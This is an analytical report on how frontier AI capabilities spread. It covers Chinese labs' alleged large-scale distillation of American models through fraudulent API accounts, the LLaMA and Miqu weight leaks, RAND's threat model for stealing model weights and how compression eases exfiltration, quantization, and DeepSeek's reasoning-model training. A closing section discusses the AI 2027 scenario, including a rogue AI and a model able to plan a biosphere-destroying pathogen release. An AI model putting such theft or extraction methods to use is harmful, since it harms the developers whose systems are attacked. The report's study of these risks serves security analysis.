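Just Security, a law and policy journal, traces the dispute over Chinese distillation to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. According to Mahmood's testimony, OpenAI sent a memo about distillation to a US House of Representatives committee in February 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

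Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to the three companies more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The exchanges focused on programming, using software tools and reasoning. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way doesn't copy the teacher's text, so the experiments above may understate how much a teacher can contribute.

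On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies believed the companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the advisory as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

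A few billion tokens is a lot of data for fine-tuning but very little for pre-training. If the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its small models averaged 4,000 tokens each, they held 3.2 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. Even 10 billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of that, so the companies must have got most of their models' general knowledge elsewhere. But the amount of data is a poor measure of how much a model gains from it. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, yet that was 150 times the number of examples used to train s1.

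### China's defence

In April, the White House accused Chinese entities of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as technology control "in the name of distillation", driven by unease about China's progress and its open models.

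Distillation is standard practice, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading laboratories use on their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, including a 2024 paper in which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train an Alibaba model. The government documents among them encourage distillation but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

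Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models. This is a weaker parallel than it sounds, because the Chinese companies chose to publish those weights. The American companies complain that customers broke the terms of a paid service, and that complaint isn't answered by showing that training on a stronger model's outputs is normal.

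### How much of the catch-up does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic attributes the companies' progress "in significant part" to distillation. In a joint report on Chinese models published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

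None of these statements comes with a measurement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The disclosures count what went out through the API, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it improved the resulting models. The sources also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls, while people close to Chinese developers have reason to credit those developers' own engineers.

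The published experiments make it hard to believe that training on a stronger model's outputs was the main reason for the early reasoning models' abilities. DeepSeek reports that its R1-Zero model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning, without a stronger model's reasoning traces. DeepSeek also says that V3's pre-training data contained answers from OpenAI's models only because they were already on web pages. This is the company's own account, and the statement about pre-training doesn't cover later stages of training. But other developers have since used similar methods successfully, so the account is plausible.

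The case that distillation contributed a lot is stronger for the models of 2026. Distillation works best on good base models, which the companies already have, and Anthropic says they targeted the skills in which Claude was most distinctive. In DeepSeek's experiment, a 32-billion-weight model scored about 26 percentage points higher on AIME with access to a teacher than without. The benefit is probably smaller for a company that can afford reinforcement learning on its own huge model, but no public experiment has measured it at that scale.

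Distillation can also shorten a follower's lag after a leader releases a new model. Anthropic says that when it launched a model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower can't distill a model that the leader hasn't released.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, expects that the abilities of distilled models will not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. He gave no date or measure of decline. If he is right, and distillation is the main reason for China's progress, Chinese models should fall further behind once access tightens, particularly in programming and tool use. If the gap stays the same despite effective blocking, the Chinese developers' account will look much more plausible.

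## What did leaked weights and quantization do to the barriers forecasters relied on?

Someone who obtains a model's weights has the model itself, not the approximation that distillation produces. In 2022, people who studied the spread of language models mostly assumed that developers could keep weights private if they chose to. Some also thought very large models would be too expensive or difficult for most people to run.

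### What people expected in 2022

Cottier's decision to leave leaks and espionage out of his study was reasonable given the evidence at the time. In a 2022 interview, Nova DasSarma of Anthropic could not think of a case in which someone had stolen a machine-learning model, but added that a victim would probably have kept it quiet. Cottier asked another specialist, Jeffrey Ladish, who knew of one example, an exercise in which Microsoft's own security team had used phishing to steal a model.

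Cottier estimated for Rethink Priorities that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run a GPT-3-like model themselves. Generating 150 million words with BLOOM would take $240 of computing and about three months of work by one excellent computer science graduate. The same text would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API but require almost no skill. Generating as much text as 1% of a year's tweets would take about $160,000 of computing and ten specialists.

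Cottier estimated that the largest viable deployment of such a model would cost $2.6 million, about 20% of its development cost (90% interval 10–68%). He concluded that anyone trying to limit the spread of these models should focus on development, where the barriers were higher. Ben Dickson thought running costs were a serious barrier too, and expected them to push smaller companies towards renting.

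### Two leaks in eleven months

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but there were already too many to remove them all. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smaller versions on a laptop, and hobbyists were soon fine-tuning their own chatbots. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk of a leak. In July, Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

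The leak therefore gave the public a model of this class about four and a half months before Meta deliberately released one. The effect may be larger, because the leaked model's popularity may have encouraged Meta to release Llama 2 openly.

Like the restraint over GPT-2, Meta's arrangement was fragile because any one of the many people who had the file could release it on their own.

The second leak involved far fewer people. On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a model with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had made by training Llama 2 further. The files were quantized, meaning they stored each weight in fewer bits than usual. Users converted them back to the ordinary format for fine-tuning,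 although this could not restore the lost precision. The leak did Mistral little harm, since the company released a stronger model within a month. In April, Meta gave away Llama 3 70B, which was at least as good as Miqu.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Even one is generous if "leading" means at the frontier, because OpenAI announced GPT-4 eleven days after LLaMA leaked, and Miqu was weaker than GPT-4. Nobody is known to have broken into a developer's servers in either case. Mistral had given Miqu's weights to the customer, and the person who leaked LLaMA had most likely received it through Meta's application process.

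There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights in 2025 or 2026. According to eSecurity Planet, the warning that American security agencies issued in September 2026 was about distillation. The public record is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

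### Who could steal a frontier model?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND then worked out what a developer would need to stop each class.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
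|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | – |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND wrote that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Read as a forecast, this implies that a top state that prioritized a particular model could probably get its weights. RAND gave no date and no probability that a state would try, so nobody can score the forecast. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

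The study's emphasis on insiders and on copies held elsewhere fits both leaks, but RAND already knew about the leaks when it wrote the study. The study also lists distillation, so the campaigns that Anthropic and the American agencies describe are large-scale uses of a method RAND had named. Sella Nevo, who led the study, told VentureBeat (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*) that it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. That looks right, although a claim that something is plausible is hard to disprove.

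RAND's assumption that size protects a model has held up less well. RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes, which would make copying them easier to notice or prevent. But a 2-terabyte file takes only about four and a half hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. Size helps only if the developer also limits how fast data can leave, as RAND recommends from level 4. With a limit of one megabyte a second, the same file would take 23 days, and a version compressed to a quarter of the size would take about six. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compression makes this kind of theft a much more serious risk. RAND's experts already disagreed about limiting transfer speeds, which some called extremely useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

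A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the leader trained them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's method to the techniques behind AI models and found them much harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents and employees' heads, and somebody can give one away in a casual conversation. The experts considered such leaks through people highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. But a thief who takes only the techniques still has to pay for a training run.

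### Sixteen bits to four

Quantization greatly reduced the hardware needed to run a model. Developers have usually stored each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, but a 4-bit weight takes only half a byte.

| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 350 GB | 87.5 GB |
| 65 billion (largest LLaMA) | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| 13 billion (LLaMA-13B) | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |

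Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the allowed values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. If the same scale also had to cover a weight of 7, the steps would have to be about ten times larger, and 0.34 would become 0. Programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks and choose a step size for each block. In llama.cpp's basic 4-bit format, each block has 32 weights and a 16-bit number for the step size, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight. The largest LLaMA then needs about 37 GB, instead of the 32.5 GB it would need at exactly 4 bits per weight.

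GPTQ, a method that Elias Frantar and colleagues published in October 2022, makes the rounding errors partly cancel out. It runs sample text through the model and rounds the weights in order, adjusting the remaining ones to offset the errors so far. If two weights are both 0.34 and their inputs are always equal, only their sum, 0.68, matters. Ordinary rounding gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.4. The sum is then 0.7, so the error falls from 0.08 to 0.02.

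The next table shows how 4-bit storage affected perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. The OPT figures come from the GPTQ paper and the LLaMA figures from llama.cpp's documentation.

| Model | Method | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Ordinary rounding | 8.34 | 10.54 |
| OPT-175B | GPTQ | 8.34 | 8.37 |
| LLaMA-7B | llama.cpp | 5.91 | 6.16 |
| LLaMA-13B | llama.cpp | 5.25 | 5.39 |

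Ordinary rounding to 3 bits made OPT-175B unusable, raising its perplexity above 7,000, while the quantization method GPTQ kept it at 8.68. At 3 bits, the weights took up about 66 GB and could fit on a single 80 GB data-centre chip. In 2022, Dickson had put the number of chips needed for the same model at 16.

Hobbyists took to quantization quickly because, for someone with a fixed amount of memory, a bigger model with less precise weights was the better choice. LLaMA-13B at 4 bits predicted text better than LLaMA-7B at 16 bits and needed only about half as much memory.

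### Why heavily trained models lose more

OPT-175B may have been an easy case, because it had seen little text for its size. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), found that quantizing a finished model does more damage the more text the model has trained on. They fitted a formula of this form for the increase in loss:

*δ* = *C* × (*D*^*a* ÷ *N*^*b*) × e^(−*P*/*c*)

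*D* is again the number of training tokens, *N* is the number of weights, and *P* is the number of bits per weight after quantization. The other letters are positive constants. More training text increases the damage, while more weights or more bits reduce it. A plausible explanation is that a heavily trained model stores more information in each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

Extra training text also improves the original model, but by less and less. If the damage from rounding keeps growing, further training eventually makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues based this on more than 465 training runs, but their largest model had only 1.7 billion weights, so the formula may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

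Tests of Meta's models in llama.cpp's documentation show the same pattern. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 300 tokens per weight and Llama 3 8B on about 1,900. A good 4-bit format raised Llama 2's perplexity by about 1.4% and Llama 3's by about 2.8%. A format of roughly 2 bits raised them by about 11% and 56%. The models differ in other ways, such as their vocabularies, so training length may not explain the whole gap. Both remained usable at 4 bits, and the serious losses came at lower precision.

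Developers have since started preparing models for 4-bit storage before they release them. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Moonshot AI stores most of Kimi K3, its 2026 model, in a 4-bit format. People who download these models get the quality the developer intended, but they can't shrink the files to a quarter of their size again, because the developer has already done so.

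### How long until it runs on a gaming card?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for models that run on a single consumer graphics card to match frontier performance. It used Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, as the reference card. After leaving memory for the program and the text being processed, the card can hold a model of roughly 40 billion weights at about 0.54 bytes per weight. Epoch AI then compared the best open models below this limit with the best models of any kind.

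| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Chatbot Arena ratings | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

The real lag is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and the lag is longest on the Arena, where users ask their own questions. The memory limit also assumes 4-bit weights, but leaderboards and developers usually test models at higher precision. The limit allows for only about 8,000 tokens of text. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about 15 GB for them instead of 6.6 GB, so the largest model the card can hold drops to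 around 25 billion weights.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the lag has stayed in the same range. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 at its medium setting both scored 42 points on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the lag was at most eight months, though GPT-5 also had a higher setting. With quantization, the Qwen model can run on a MacBook.

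The match was uneven across tests. Qwen scored 55 to GPT-5's 46 on agentic tasks, but −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap in factual recall to Qwen's smaller size, since models with more weights recall more facts. People may therefore wait less than the index suggests for a local model that can use software tools, but much longer for one that is a reliable source of facts.

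*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares the best open models for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. By May, Qwen3.6 27B had reached 46 points on an index of test scores, up from 10 for the best model two years earlier. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which overstates the result, because a model with 40 points isn't twice as intelligent as one with 20.

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a leading open model from Z.ai. This forecast is more cautious than Epoch AI's trend implies, and nobody can score it until around the end of 2027.

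### The best open models still need servers

The best open models can require a lot of hardware. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion weights, 16 times as many as GPT-3.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its network is divided into parts, 896 in this case, and it picks 16 of them for each token. It uses only about 104 billion weights per token, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests. But the next token may use different parts, so a fast system has to keep all of them in memory. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. The released version takes up about 1.56 terabytes, nearly the combined memory of 49 RTX 5090s.

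Anyone can download K3, but most people will use it on somebody else's computers because running it takes expensive hardware. The smallest practical Nvidia system for K3 has eight B300 chips with 288 GB of memory each, and machines like this typically cost several hundred thousand dollars. Northflank, which sells cloud hosting, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving the model to customers.

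### Was running a model ever the barrier?

Within months, hardware was no longer much of a barrier to running a model with a fixed level of capability. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and at 4 bits it fitted on an ordinary laptop or gaming card. Cottier's estimate of hundreds to thousands of people became far too low about three months after his study appeared, and llama.cpp removed most of the three months of skilled work. His estimate held up better for models as large as GPT-3, the size he had assumed, because even at 4 bits such a model takes 87.5 GB, too much for a single gaming card.

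Dickson's expectation was wrong for models at GPT-3's level but has been more accurate at the frontier, where a suitable machine costs about as much as the $400,000 one he described in 2022. Renting one makes the price less of an obstacle, as it did then. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

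Cottier was most wrong about the largest deployment. In February 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the hardware for ChatGPT cost about $694,000 a day. At that rate, OpenAI would have exceeded Cottier's $2.6 million estimate in four days, and the $49 million he estimated for developing GPT-3 in about ten weeks. The actual ratio of deployment cost to development cost therefore soon passed the top of his 90% interval. He had underestimated how many people would want to use such a model. His advice to concentrate on development still applies to small users, who need only one working copy, but serving users worldwide turned out to be very expensive too.

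### Did withheld weights stay withheld?

Weights did not become public when the developer kept the only copies. No public copy of GPT-3, GPT-4, or the flagship Claude and Gemini models is known to have appeared. A 2022 forecast that OpenAI's withheld weights would not become public within four years would have been correct, although it would not have covered secret theft.

Weights that developers shared with selected outsiders were a much weaker barrier. LLaMA leaked about a week after its restricted release, and Stable Diffusion had leaked during a similar limited release in 2022. Other restricted releases may not have leaked, and people notice leaks more than uneventful releases, so these cases don't give a reliable leak rate. They do show that forecasters should treat weights as likely to become public once many outsiders have the file, even if the developer calls the release restricted.

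Cottier recommended that leading developers spend more on information security, and he never predicted that leaks would remain unimportant. But his list of routes was incomplete as a forecast because it omitted leaks, and LLaMA leaked to the public three months later.

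## Did the rapid reproduction of reasoning models refute the forecasts of a widening gap?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that keeping training methods secret would soon put a few American companies far ahead of everyone else. Three months later, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 and kept most of the training details secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar benchmark scores.

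### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner made the prediction in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought open models were good in 2024 because the leading labs had published nearly all their methods until a couple of years earlier. The labs had since stopped publishing them, and universities contributed little. He therefore expected "far more divergence ahead" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models, with dramatic changes within a couple of years.

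He also estimated that if American laboratories could defend their secrets, the advantage might equal having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year. At that rate, a follower would need ten times the compute only if its methods were two years behind, and 100 times only if they were four years behind.

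Aschenbrenner predicted that the gap would grow unless American laboratories "instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". He also predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Together the two predictions are hard to refute, because he could blame a leak if the gap failed to grow. Reasoning models are a better test than most, because he had named reinforcement learning as a possible source of the next big advance and OpenAI then tried to keep its version secret.

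### What OpenAI revealed about o1

Earlier models could write out their working when asked, but they often followed a wrong step to a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) explained that o1 had been trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. It learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. When o1 answered each problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, the score rose to 83%.

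OpenAI also showed that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more reasoning time per question, but did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute. It showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, citing competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor reasoning that no one had trained to look acceptable.

This protected the details but revealed the two facts a competitor most needed: that reinforcement learning could make a language model reason much better, and that spending more on it kept improving the results. Cottier had found that this kind of publicity did more than anything else to speed up the developers who followed GPT-3.

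### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek already had a strong base model, V3, and its own reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Its researchers had published GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company combined the two. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program rewards each answer for being correct and for following the required format. This method suits mathematics and programming because software can check a final answer against the known solution or run code against tests.

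GRPO then compares each answer's reward, *r*, with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

*A* = (*r* − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

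The standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without any worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers to roughly 208,000 different questions. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. So for R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

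There is no public evidence that DeepSeek got OpenAI's training method through a leak. Alibaba also followed quickly. Its QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, had already beaten o1-preview, the early version of o1, on AIME. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and method, so later followers did not have to rediscover the method.

### Did an open model surpass o1?

Contrary to Aschenbrenner's forecast, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investment firm Air Street Capital, predicted in October 2024 that within a year an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this a "Hit", citing R1's results on AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

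DeepSeek's own comparison, which uses a version of o1 from December 2024, is closer than that grade suggests.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
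| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 scored higher than o1 on all three tests cited in the grade, but by less than one percentage point each. Across the ten tests for which DeepSeek had scores for both models, each model scored higher on five. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so small differences may come from how each company ran the tests. "Surpasses" is therefore too strong, and "matches on most reasoning tests, with weaker factual knowledge" would be accurate. Users' votes support this description, since R1 shared first place with o1 in the Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking four days after R1's release.

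The forecast still deserves credit. It set a deadline and named the model to beat, and R1 appeared about nine months before that deadline. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* ranks it as the report's best prediction by difficulty. The report's forecasts generally carry a risk of being wrong. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of test scores to measure how long open models took to catch up, and put R1 130 days behind, exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. On AIME, R1 was far better than o1-preview, which scored 44.6%. Counting from the December version of o1, which DeepSeek used in its comparison, the lag was only about five weeks. But OpenAI had already published high scores for the full o1 in September, so 130 days is a better measure of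 how long DeepSeek took to catch up with OpenAI's capabilities.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

R1 became famous partly because people believed that DeepSeek had built it for less than $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run of V3, R1's base model. The table breaks the figure down by the stages in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and adds DeepSeek's figures for R1.

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
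|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |

DeepSeek added the cost figures for R1 in a later version of its paper. They total $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3, and exclude its earlier trials on a smaller model. Everything in the table adds up to about $5.9 million, which is the cost for someone who already knew exactly what to do and could rent the chips.

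The pre-training figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 takes about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate was lower than DeepSeek's, at $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper chip time. This check is only partly independent, because outsiders can measure V3's size from the published weights but have to trust DeepSeek on how much text it trained on.

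DeepSeek spent far more than $5.6 million as a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm the reports. At about $20,000 per chip, even the 2,048 chips in the cluster that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy. A new company without chips or experienced staff could not have copied DeepSeek for $5.6 million.

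### Was V3 cheaper than expected?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and he thought V3 was worse than the best American models by a factor of about two in effective training cost. A model like V3 should therefore cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models of a year earlier. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3 was on trend at best.

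His eightfold figure assumes a full year of progress, but he also described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in 7 to 10 months, or 4.5 to 6.3 after allowing for V3's lower quality. The table shows how much Sonnet must have cost for V3's $5.6 million to be exactly on trend. If Sonnet cost more than this, V3's cost was below trend.

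| Assumptions | Expected saving | Cost of Sonnet that puts V3 on trend |
|---|---|---|
| One year of progress; V3 worse by a factor of two | 8 times | $45 million |
| 7–10 months of progress; V3 worse by a factor of two | 4.5–6.3 times | $25–35 million |
| 7–10 months of progress; V3 equally good | 2.2–3.2 times | $13–18 million |

Suppose Sonnet cost $30 million. V3 would then have been 5.4 times cheaper, which is a smaller reduction than Amodei expected, about what the trend predicts under the second set of assumptions, and up to 2.4 times what it predicts under the third. The fairest quality assumption depends on the task. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Sonnet on competition mathematics by 90.2% to 78.3% but lost on fixing software bugs by 42.0% to 50.8%. Amodei supplied every number in his argument, including one he would not state exactly, and he was defending export controls that his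 company supports. Even so, no reasonable choice of numbers makes V3 more than a few times cheaper than expected.

A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is less favourable to him. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that training Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips and for comparable or worse performance. Meta released it only five months before V3, and a fourfold annual decline would predict a decline of only about 1.8 times over that period. But Meta had chosen a compute-intensive design that used all 405 billion weights for every token, whereas V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion. The difference in training time may therefore be due as much to Meta's inefficiency as to DeepSeek's efficiency.

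V3 was therefore a very good result on an existing trend, and anyone who had projected that trend should have expected a similar model around then. As Amodei acknowledged, people had not expected a Chinese company to get there first.

Amodei also wrote that making R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap, and he was right, since DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000. His other prediction fared worse. He explained that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could temporarily make good reasoning models. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as companies spent more. He gave no date, but it was still true nearly two years later, which is too long to count as "rapidly". Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others kept releasing strong reasoning models, although distillation from American models may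 have helped some of them.

### Should "AI 2027" have included open models?

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American company and a Chinese rival race to build AI far more capable than people. The scenario does not include open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, a LessWrong post, called this omission a serious mistake. The post also said that Aschenbrenner's forecast of a widening gap was not holding up well, since Epoch AI estimated that open models were only about a year behind.

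The post's main argument was about danger rather than the race. In the scenario, a model in February 2028 can plan the release of an engineered organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029, yet the story runs to 2030 without mentioning this. The writer asked why the scenario treats a rogue AI as terrifying in 2027 but doesn't mention the danger once people everywhere could run an equivalent model in 2028.

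Kokotajlo answered in the comments that open models would not be good enough before 2028 to make a supervirus on their own, and that few groups wanted to make one. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him that, say, ten groups wanted to and lacked only the expertise. From 2028 on, he expected superintelligent systems with access to intelligence agencies' data to find and stop such groups. He thought a small laboratory might release an open model in 2028 that matched the leading model of February 2027, but he wasn't sure anyone would. He repeatedly said he was "not confident" in this account, and added that the scenario had very limited space.

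His most general reply was that a year is a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up AI research, "it is so long that it means irrelevance". This reasoning works if research accelerates that much. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, so the capability gap could grow even if the lag got shorter. But followers would also get models that speed up research after the lag, so the size of the leader's advantage would depend on how long the acceleration lasted. When the post's writer asked for evidence, Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario's own research on how fast AI would improve.

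Kokotajlo's defence is reasonable if the scenario is mainly about who wins the race. It is weaker as an account of risk, because an attacker doesn't need the best model, only one that is good enough. The argument that defenders will have superintelligence also doesn't cover the years before they have it. Lags measured since the post have mostly been shorter than the year it assumed, which makes the omission harder to justify. Nobody can yet test the claim about irrelevance, because the scenario's intelligence explosion starts in 2027.

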